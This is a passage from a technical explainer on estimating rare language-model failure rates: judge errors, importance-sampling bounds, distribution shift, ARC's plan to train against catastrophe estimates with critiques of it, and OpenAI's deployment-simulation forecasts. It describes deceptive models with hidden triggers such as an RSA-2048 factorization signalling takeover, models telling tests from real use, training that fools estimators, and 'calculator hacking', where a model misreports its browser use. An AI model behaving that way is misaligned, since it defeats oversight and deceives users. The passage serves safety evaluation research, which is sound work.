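Neither ranking is enough to decide which method to use on a real failure. The corrected scores give credit for information that an evaluator couldn't extract without reference probabilities. The uncorrected scores treat a zero as a report that the failure is almost impossible. In practice, an evaluator would know that the search had found nothing and could use the plain-sampling limit of about $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ for 65,536 runs instead. If an activation estimate were a thousand times too low, the evaluator would have no similar sign that it was wrong.

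At $\alpha = 1.5$, guessing $10^{-7}$ for every token would give an average loss of about 5, lower than that of any of the four methods without correction. This constant guess works only because all the tokens have probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and nobody would know such a range for a real failure. But it shows that the better of two activation methods can still estimate individual probabilities poorly.

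### Noise in the reference probabilities

The rarest tokens appeared only about five times in the reference runs, so even a perfect estimator would have an average loss of roughly 0.1 on them. That is negligible compared with uncorrected losses of 18 or more, but less so compared with corrected losses of 1.4 to 2.2.

The cutoff at $10^{-9}$ adds a small bias. Some tokens with true probabilities just below it got into the test because they happened to appear more often than expected. Their reference probabilities are too high, so accurate estimates look too low.

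To see whether noise affected the ranking, Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison using only tokens that appeared at least 20 or at least 50 times. At $\alpha = 1.5$, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model, probably because the filter removes the rarest tokens, on which GA-AMLS has its biggest advantage. Among tokens that appeared 50 to 199 times, whose reference values are accurate to about 14%, GA-AMLS's loss was still less than half of QLD's on all three models.

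### When the judge makes more mistakes than the model

A program can check without error whether a model produced a certain token. Judging whether an answer is harmful is much less reliable, and when harmful answers are rare, the judge's mistakes can easily outnumber them.

Suppose a model fails once in a million outputs, and the judge catches every failure but also flags one harmless output in 10,000. Among ten million outputs, the judge flags about ten real failures and 1,000 harmless outputs. About 99% of the flagged outputs are false alarms, so the estimated probability is about 100 times too high. Drawing more samples reduces the random error in this estimate but does not correct the bias.

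Human review can correct it. If people read all 1,010 flagged outputs and make no mistakes, they find the ten real failures and get an estimate of $10^{-6}$, with a 95% interval from $4.8 \times 10^{-7}$ to $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$. Reading a random 100 saves time, but the sample has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no real failures. In that case, the reviewers could conclude only that the rate of flagged failures is probably below $3 \times 10^{-6}$.

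Subtracting the judge's false-positive rate is a poor substitute for reading the flagged outputs, because a relative error of 1% in that rate would be as large as the failure probability. Measuring the rate that precisely takes about 10,000 false positives, which means running the judge on 100 million outputs known to be harmless.

Importance sampling makes some mistakes matter much more than others. Suppose an altered model fails in half its answers, each with a weight of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, and refuses in the other half, each with a weight of about 2. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the failures give the correct estimate of $10^{-6}$. But the same judge has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the 500 refusals, and one such mistake raises the estimate to 0.002. An evaluator can find these mistakes quickly by reading the flagged answers with the largest weights first.

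Reviewing the flagged outputs cannot recover failures that the judge missed. If the judge misses half of all failures, a perfect review of the outputs it flagged among the ten million finds about five failures and gives an estimate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The other five are among the almost ten million unflagged outputs. Reading 3,000 of those and finding no failures shows only that fewer than one in 1,000 is a failure.

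Testing the judge on an altered model's answers is more practical because they contain many failures. If people identify 100 failures without seeing the judge's verdicts and the judge catches 80, dividing the reviewed estimate by 0.8 corrects for the misses. This works only if the original model's failures are about as easy for the judge to recognize as the altered model's. Reading answers that scored just below the cutoff may reveal failures that are harder to recognize. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could also produce harm that escapes detection altogether.

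The paper acknowledges that language-model judges make mistakes, but doesn't report an error rate for the one it uses. The StrongREJECT judge is a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2B, a small model, and grades answers from 1 to 5. Its instructions describe grades 2 to 4 as partial help that may be vague or incorrect. The cutoff of 0.75 corresponds to a grade of 4, so some of the answers counted as harmful may be of little use to a criminal.

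Angell and colleagues' counts put a rough upper limit on the judge's false-positive rate. Two false positives in every 100,000 answers would explain the whole Olmo-3-7B result, so the rate on that model's answers was at most about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, if it was the same for every request. With that false-positive rate and a true failure rate of $10^{-6}$, about 95% of the outputs the judge flagged would be false positives. The false-positive rate could also be higher on answers from an altered model, which may look quite different from anything Olmo normally writes.

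## Deciding what the number can be used for

Suppose an evaluator has estimated that a model fails once in $10^8$ queries, and the estimate has passed every available check. A developer could reasonably use it to compare two versions of the model or to decide which failure to fix first. The developer would have a harder time justifying a promise to users that the model fails less than once in $10^7$ queries, because that promise needs an upper limit on the probability, not just an estimate.

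### Estimates, bounds and proofs

An estimate may be too low by an unknown factor, while a statistical upper bound is too low in at most a stated share of tests, usually 5%. A proven upper bound cannot be too low. Formal verification gave such a bound for the safe cases of the small collision network.

| Method | What it gives | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Upper bound of about $3/n$ after $n$ clean runs | Independent draws from the stated input distribution, and a judge that misses no failures |
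| Importance sampling | Estimate and lower bound; an upper bound only with a cap on the weights | Correct probabilities under both distributions |
| Splitting of partial answers | Estimate and lower bound; an upper bound if the tester has an exact sample of a failure | The program assigns and combines the weights correctly |
| Milestone tests for agents | Upper bound | The agent must pass every milestone in order, and its history never improves its chances at the next one |
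| Activation extrapolation and splitting among activations | Estimate | Independence, or an assumed shape for the tail |
| Forecasting from a smaller sample | Estimate | The unmeasured tail continues the measured one |
| Formal verification | Proof | The network is small enough to analyze, and a formula describes the failure |

A bound's 95% confidence level accounts only for random sampling error. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the main assumption is false, the evaluator shouldn't be 95% confident in the bound.

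### An unbiased estimate that is usually too low

An unbiased estimator can return almost zero in 95% of runs and very high values in the other 5%, so you can't judge how high the true probability $P$ could be from a single run or from the median of several.

Markov's inequality limits how often such an estimator can be too high. If an estimate $X$ is never negative and has mean $P$, then

$$\Pr[X \ge tP] \le \frac{1}{t}.$$

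If $X$ reached $tP$ more often than this, those runs alone would push the average above $P$. Setting $t = 20$ gives the lower bound used for importance sampling, which is one twentieth of the estimate. The inequality doesn't limit how often $X$ can be far below $P$, so it gives no upper bound.

A cap on the importance weights can supply one. If no failing draw can have a weight above $W$, the average can't depend on a few enormous weights that hardly ever appear. A standard result, the Chernoff bound, then shows that the average of $n$ independent draws falls below $P/2$ with probability at most $e^{-nP/(8W)}$. Writing $\hat P$ for that average, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that

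$$P \le \max\left(2\hat P,\; \frac{24W}{n}\right).$$

With the half-and-half mixture of original and altered models, $W$ is at most 2. The second term is then 0.048 for 1,000 answers, which is 16 times the limit from 1,000 runs of plain sampling with no failures. To get a bound of $10^{-8}$ from 1,000 answers, $W$ would have to be about $4 \times 10^{-7}$. That means the altered model would have to make every possible failing answer at least 2.4 million times as likely, including kinds of failure nobody has thought of.

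### When the inputs change

All these numbers refer to one input distribution. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of query $x$ in testing, $p'(x)$ its probability in deployment, and $f(x)$ the per-query probability of failure. If no query becomes more than $K$ times likelier in deployment, then

$$P' = \sum_x p'(x) f(x) \le K \sum_x p(x) f(x) = KP.$$

The failure probability therefore rises by at most a factor of $K$, and multiplying any upper bound on it by $K$ gives a bound that still holds. In the coding-assistant example, disk-space questions grew from 1% of requests to 50%, so $K$ is 50. The limit of $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ from 65,536 clean runs would become $2.3 \times 10^{-3}$. The probability rises by the full factor of $K$ only if every failing query becomes $K$ times likelier, which is roughly what an attacker tries to achieve.

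$K$ is hard to know. A developer can measure how the share of a broad topic changes, but the rule applies to individual queries. If a jailbreak prompt has probability $10^{-30}$ in the test distribution and then spreads online until it makes up one query in a million, $K$ is $10^{24}$.

A weaker version allows for exceptions. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of deployment traffic made up of queries that became more than $K$ times likelier. Even if all of them fail,

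$$P' \le KP + \varepsilon.$$

With $P = 10^{-8}$ and $K = 100$, the first term is $10^{-6}$. If one query in 10,000 is of a new kind, the second term is $10^{-4}$, and making $P$ smaller barely lowers the total. For very rare failures, the share of unfamiliar queries can easily matter more than the estimate.

An evaluator could try to keep $K$ small by testing on a very wide distribution. Suppose every sequence of 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 is equally likely. A trigger consisting of 30 specific tokens then has probability

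$$50{,}000^{-30} \approx 10^{-141}.$$

If the trigger appears in one deployed query in a billion, $K$ is still about $10^{132}$. To detect the trigger, an estimator would have to distinguish a probability of $10^{-141}$ from zero, while the smallest reference probabilities measured are around $10^{-9}$. Using a language model to write the inputs would help if the trigger looks like ordinary text. If each of its tokens had a probability of 1/20 given those before it, the whole trigger would have probability $10^{-39}$, still far too small to check by sampling.

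### The proposal to train the estimate down

In September 2024, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center proposed using estimates over such wide distributions as a training signal. His example is an AI engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. It must never suggest one that would cause large-scale harm. The proposal has four parts:

1. Build a catastrophe detector with a strict definition of catastrophe. Xu would count the destruction of all life on Earth, but not a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.
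2. Have a red team describe a distribution of inputs wide enough to give some probability, however small, to inputs that could cause a catastrophe in deployment. The team could add noise to training inputs or have other AI systems rewrite them.
3. Estimate how often the model would set off the detector on that distribution, using a method that doesn't have to find an example.
4. Train the model to lower the estimate, then let the red team look for a distribution on which it is high again.

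The detector could be a weaker, trusted AI system. Xu suggests giving it more time than the assistant gets, letting it question the assistant about each part of a plan, and having it flag anything it doesn't understand. He assumes running the detector on every action after release would cost too much. In an emergency, blocking an action could itself be catastrophic if there were no safe alternative.

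Xu argues that the estimates only have to be precise enough to tell a deceptive model from a harmless one. A catastrophic action is complicated, so a harmless model is very unlikely to take one by accident, while a deceptive model sometimes chooses to. Even if the deceptive model is very good at recognizing tests, it should occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity.

Suppose that an action counts as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 respects, and that the model has an internal feature for each, active on 1% of inputs. Treating the features as independent gives a probability of $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$. If the model has a plan that activates all 20 together, the true probability could be far higher, so a useful estimator would have to find the connection between them, which no existing estimator can do for a large language model.

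### What training against an estimate changes

Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, in which a red team finds inputs that cause failures and the developer trains the model to handle them correctly. The estimate is a weighted sum over the failure-causing inputs the search found, so training can lower it only by making the model fail less on those inputs. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero and there is nothing to train on.

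An activation-based estimate can be positive before anyone has found a failure. In the GLD example, an average logit difference of $-12$ gave an estimate of about $10^{-9}$. Training that moved the average to $-14$ would lower the estimate to about $10^{-12}$. That training might suppress failures that no search would have found, but it might also lower the logit difference only on ordinary inputs and leave a hidden trigger intact, if a separate part of the network handles the trigger.

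The Alignment Research Center points out that developers could use gradient descent to lower the estimated probability if the estimate varied smoothly with the model's weights. QLD's estimate is a count of combinations, which changes in jumps, so it would need smoothing first. In its 2024 experiments on language models, the center measured probabilities but did not train the models to lower them.

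A related method, latent adversarial training, already avoids searching for failing inputs. It looks for small changes to a model's activations that would cause bad behavior, then trains the model to behave well despite them. The center compares this to sampling from ordinary activations with Gaussian noise added. Some of these altered activations may not correspond to any possible input, so the method can train the model against failures that could never happen.

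### Triggers that nobody can write down in advance

David Matolcsi, who worked at the center for a year, criticizes the plan in the post *Low Probability Estimation*. The center recommends his series of posts in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

One of his objections uses an example from Paul Christiano, who founded the center. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two secret primes. A deceptive model could behave well until someone shows it those primes, which it would take as a sign that the year is late enough for a takeover. The model could check the primes by multiplying them, so its weights would not have to contain them. A random guess at one of the primes would be right about once in $10^{308}$ tries. Any distribution written beforehand would give the trigger almost no probability, and Matolcsi expects the training signal to be lost in the noise.

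This trigger also weakens the argument that a deceptive model will sometimes mistake a test for reality. A model that waits for a correct factorization is very hard to fool, because the testers can't produce one.

The center replies that the estimator should understand future inputs as well as the AI system does. If the model expects someone to factor the number one day, the estimate should include that expectation. Matolcsi answers that this requires extracting a belief that the model wants to hide. The center had already been working on this problem, which it calls eliciting latent knowledge, and Matolcsi sees no proposed solution.

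Finding the check in the weights might be easier than finding the primes, and an analyst who found the check could remove it without knowing the primes. But no general method can be expected to find or measure every hidden condition, because accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary program is computationally intractable.

Xu illustrates the center's response with a model that misbehaves when its input satisfies a particular logical formula. Each clause of the formula is true for seven out of eight random inputs. If the formula has 100 clauses and was chosen at random, a sensible estimate of the probability that a random input causes misbehavior is $(7/8)^{100}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$. This estimate will be too low if training selected a formula that inputs satisfy much more often. But training found that formula with limited computation, so Xu hopes that a parallel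 process with similar resources could track why training selected it and correct the estimate.

Matolcsi doubts that this standard is clear enough to aim for. Researchers at the center say an estimate needs to reflect only what the model, or the process that trained it, knows. He writes that he tried for a year to understand what this means and still can't explain it. However, a researcher who has since returned to the center commented on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, another post in the series, that the center's answers to most of these questions are much clearer in 2026 than in 2025.

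### False alarms and estimators that training can fool

A very wide distribution contains many inputs that no user would send. Some will set off the detector by accident, just as strange images can fool an image classifier. These false alarms can easily outnumber the real catastrophes, as they can with a judge of ordinary failures. A stricter definition of catastrophe reduces false alarms but may exclude some real catastrophes.

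A narrower and more realistic distribution would also help, but Matolcsi thinks it would be very hard to write. The red team would have to describe a complicated range of believable situations and predict, without being able to name a single example, that the model might misbehave somewhere within it.

The detector can also miss catastrophic actions. Xu accepts a detector that catches a given catastrophe only occasionally, because a deceptive model would still get a higher estimate than a harmless one. The plan fails if the detector can never catch some catastrophic actions and the model can identify which ones.

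Errors in the estimator are more dangerous when the estimate is used in training, because training rewards any change that lowers it. In one of the center's examples, a network calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, stores the answer, calculates it again in the next layer, and outputs 1 if the two answers match. They always match, so the network always outputs 1. An estimator that works through one layer at a time and can't model the function treats the two answers as independent coin flips, so it estimates the probability of a 1 as one half. If the network repeated the comparison in 20 layers, the estimate would fall to about one in a million, although the true probability would still be 1.

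Ordinary training might never produce this structure, but training against the estimate would favor the structure if it made a failure look rarer. Xu considers layer-by-layer modeling fundamentally flawed for this reason, and wants methods that model the whole network at once. A developer could also keep a second estimator out of training and use it as a check. If the two estimates diverge, the training has probably exploited an error in the first estimator.

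### Estimates for ordinary deployment

The probability of some failures depends on facts about users that the model's weights may not contain. Matolcsi imagines a model that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once. If each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts, assuming independence gives a probability of $8 \times 10^{-12}$. If the three always appear together, the probability is $2 \times 10^{-4}$, which is 25 million times higher. Analyzing the network can't settle which estimate is more accurate, because that depends on what people write.

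He accepts that an estimate limited to the model's own knowledge might still expose a deliberate plan, but he expects it to be of little use for accidental misbehavior, since a model has no particular reason to know how often users will trigger it. His test question is how often ChatGPT, given ten random English words, would write at least 100 words and end with "I want to kill you". He thinks nobody could reliably estimate this, because too many unlikely routes lead to that ending.

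In *Competing with sampling*, the center's researchers write that matching sampling is the most they can hope for on networks in general. An estimator that only matches sampling in general could still do better on particular networks, but a developer would need reason to believe a given model was one of them.

### Forecasts from recorded conversations

OpenAI has tried a more direct approach to ordinary deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model wrote the next reply, and another model judged whether it showed any of 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the researchers judged real conversations with the new model in the same way and compared the rates.

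OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) uses plain sampling with unusually realistic inputs. It covers about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. It reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and that the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

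| Behavior | Observed with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The researchers compared nine of their forecasts with OpenAI's existing tests for disallowed content, and six of the nine were too low. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. If the release limit had been 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed based on the forecast, but its observed rate would have been 3.5 times the limit.

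The forecasts were better at predicting large changes. When the rate of a behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they got the direction right 84% of the time. For disallowed content alone, they were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. But the simulation's average score was no better than that of simply assuming GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2, and it beat that assumption on only 11 of 20 behaviors.

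The largest errors came more from differences between the simulation and the real product than from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for common failures and successive versions of one chatbot, but it doesn't show that $K$ is small for individual queries or that rare failures would change as little.

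OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered. According to the paper, the team made them without knowing the outcome, but some of the final versions were made after the release. The team registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They later corrected two mistakes in the figures used for comparison.

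A record of past errors can give a developer a safety margin. If the next behavior can be treated as a random draw from the same group as these 20, there is at most a one-in-21 chance that its forecast will be more than 21 times too low. Multiplying the forecast by 21 would then give an upper limit with about 95% confidence. The margin doesn't apply to a catastrophic failure that nobody has counted, because such a failure doesn't belong to that group.

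### A bound on new kinds of misbehavior

Williams and colleagues also calculated a statistical bound for kinds of misbehavior that were not on their list. They audited about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release, and assumed that there are at most ten new kinds of misbehavior and that the audit would detect any kind that appears at least ten times.

To keep the total chance of error at 5%, each of the ten kinds can have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The smallest rate $\theta$ that meets this condition satisfies

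$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(700{,}000,\,\theta) < 10] = 0.005,$$

which gives $\theta \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-5}$, or one in 35,000. At that rate, a misbehavior would appear 20 times in the sample on average. The audit found no new kind, so under these assumptions none was as common as that.

The bound is about seven times weaker than the $3/n$ limit for a single known behavior with a perfect judge, mainly because the audit needs ten examples. The main evidence that the audit works comes from calculator hacking, a behavior that first appeared with GPT-5.1. A later analysis showed that auditing simulated conversations would have found it before release. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence of how well the audit finds subtle or deliberately hidden misbehavior.

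### How far current practice reaches

Models are less likely to recognize a test that uses realistic conversations. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell evaluations from real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of traditional test runs as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Agents are harder to simulate, because their actions depend on files and services that keep changing. In a test on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a second model imitated the tools' responses. When it had access to the original session, the code and records of past tool use, another model could barely tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

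Outside evaluators generally can't obtain private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts identified the better of two models 64% of the time. An outsider could use these forecasts for a rough comparison, but they would be weak evidence that a model meets a strict limit.

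OpenAI writes that it has used the simulations to find gaps in its other tests and to inform decisions about releases. Its system cards and launch decisions still use the older tests with difficult prompts. Williams and colleagues say that the forecasts can inform a decision to release, but they don't specify a rate that would prevent one or give a probability for failures too rare to appear in the sample. Jones and colleagues at Anthropic have extrapolated beyond their samples, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk, but this was an experiment on selected questions.

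Williams and colleagues acknowledge that simulating one million conversations would probably not reveal a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. They suggest choosing conversations in which misbehavior is more likely and correcting for that choice afterward, which is a form of importance sampling. They add that even this would not work if the failure depends on a new tool or ability that the old conversations never involve.
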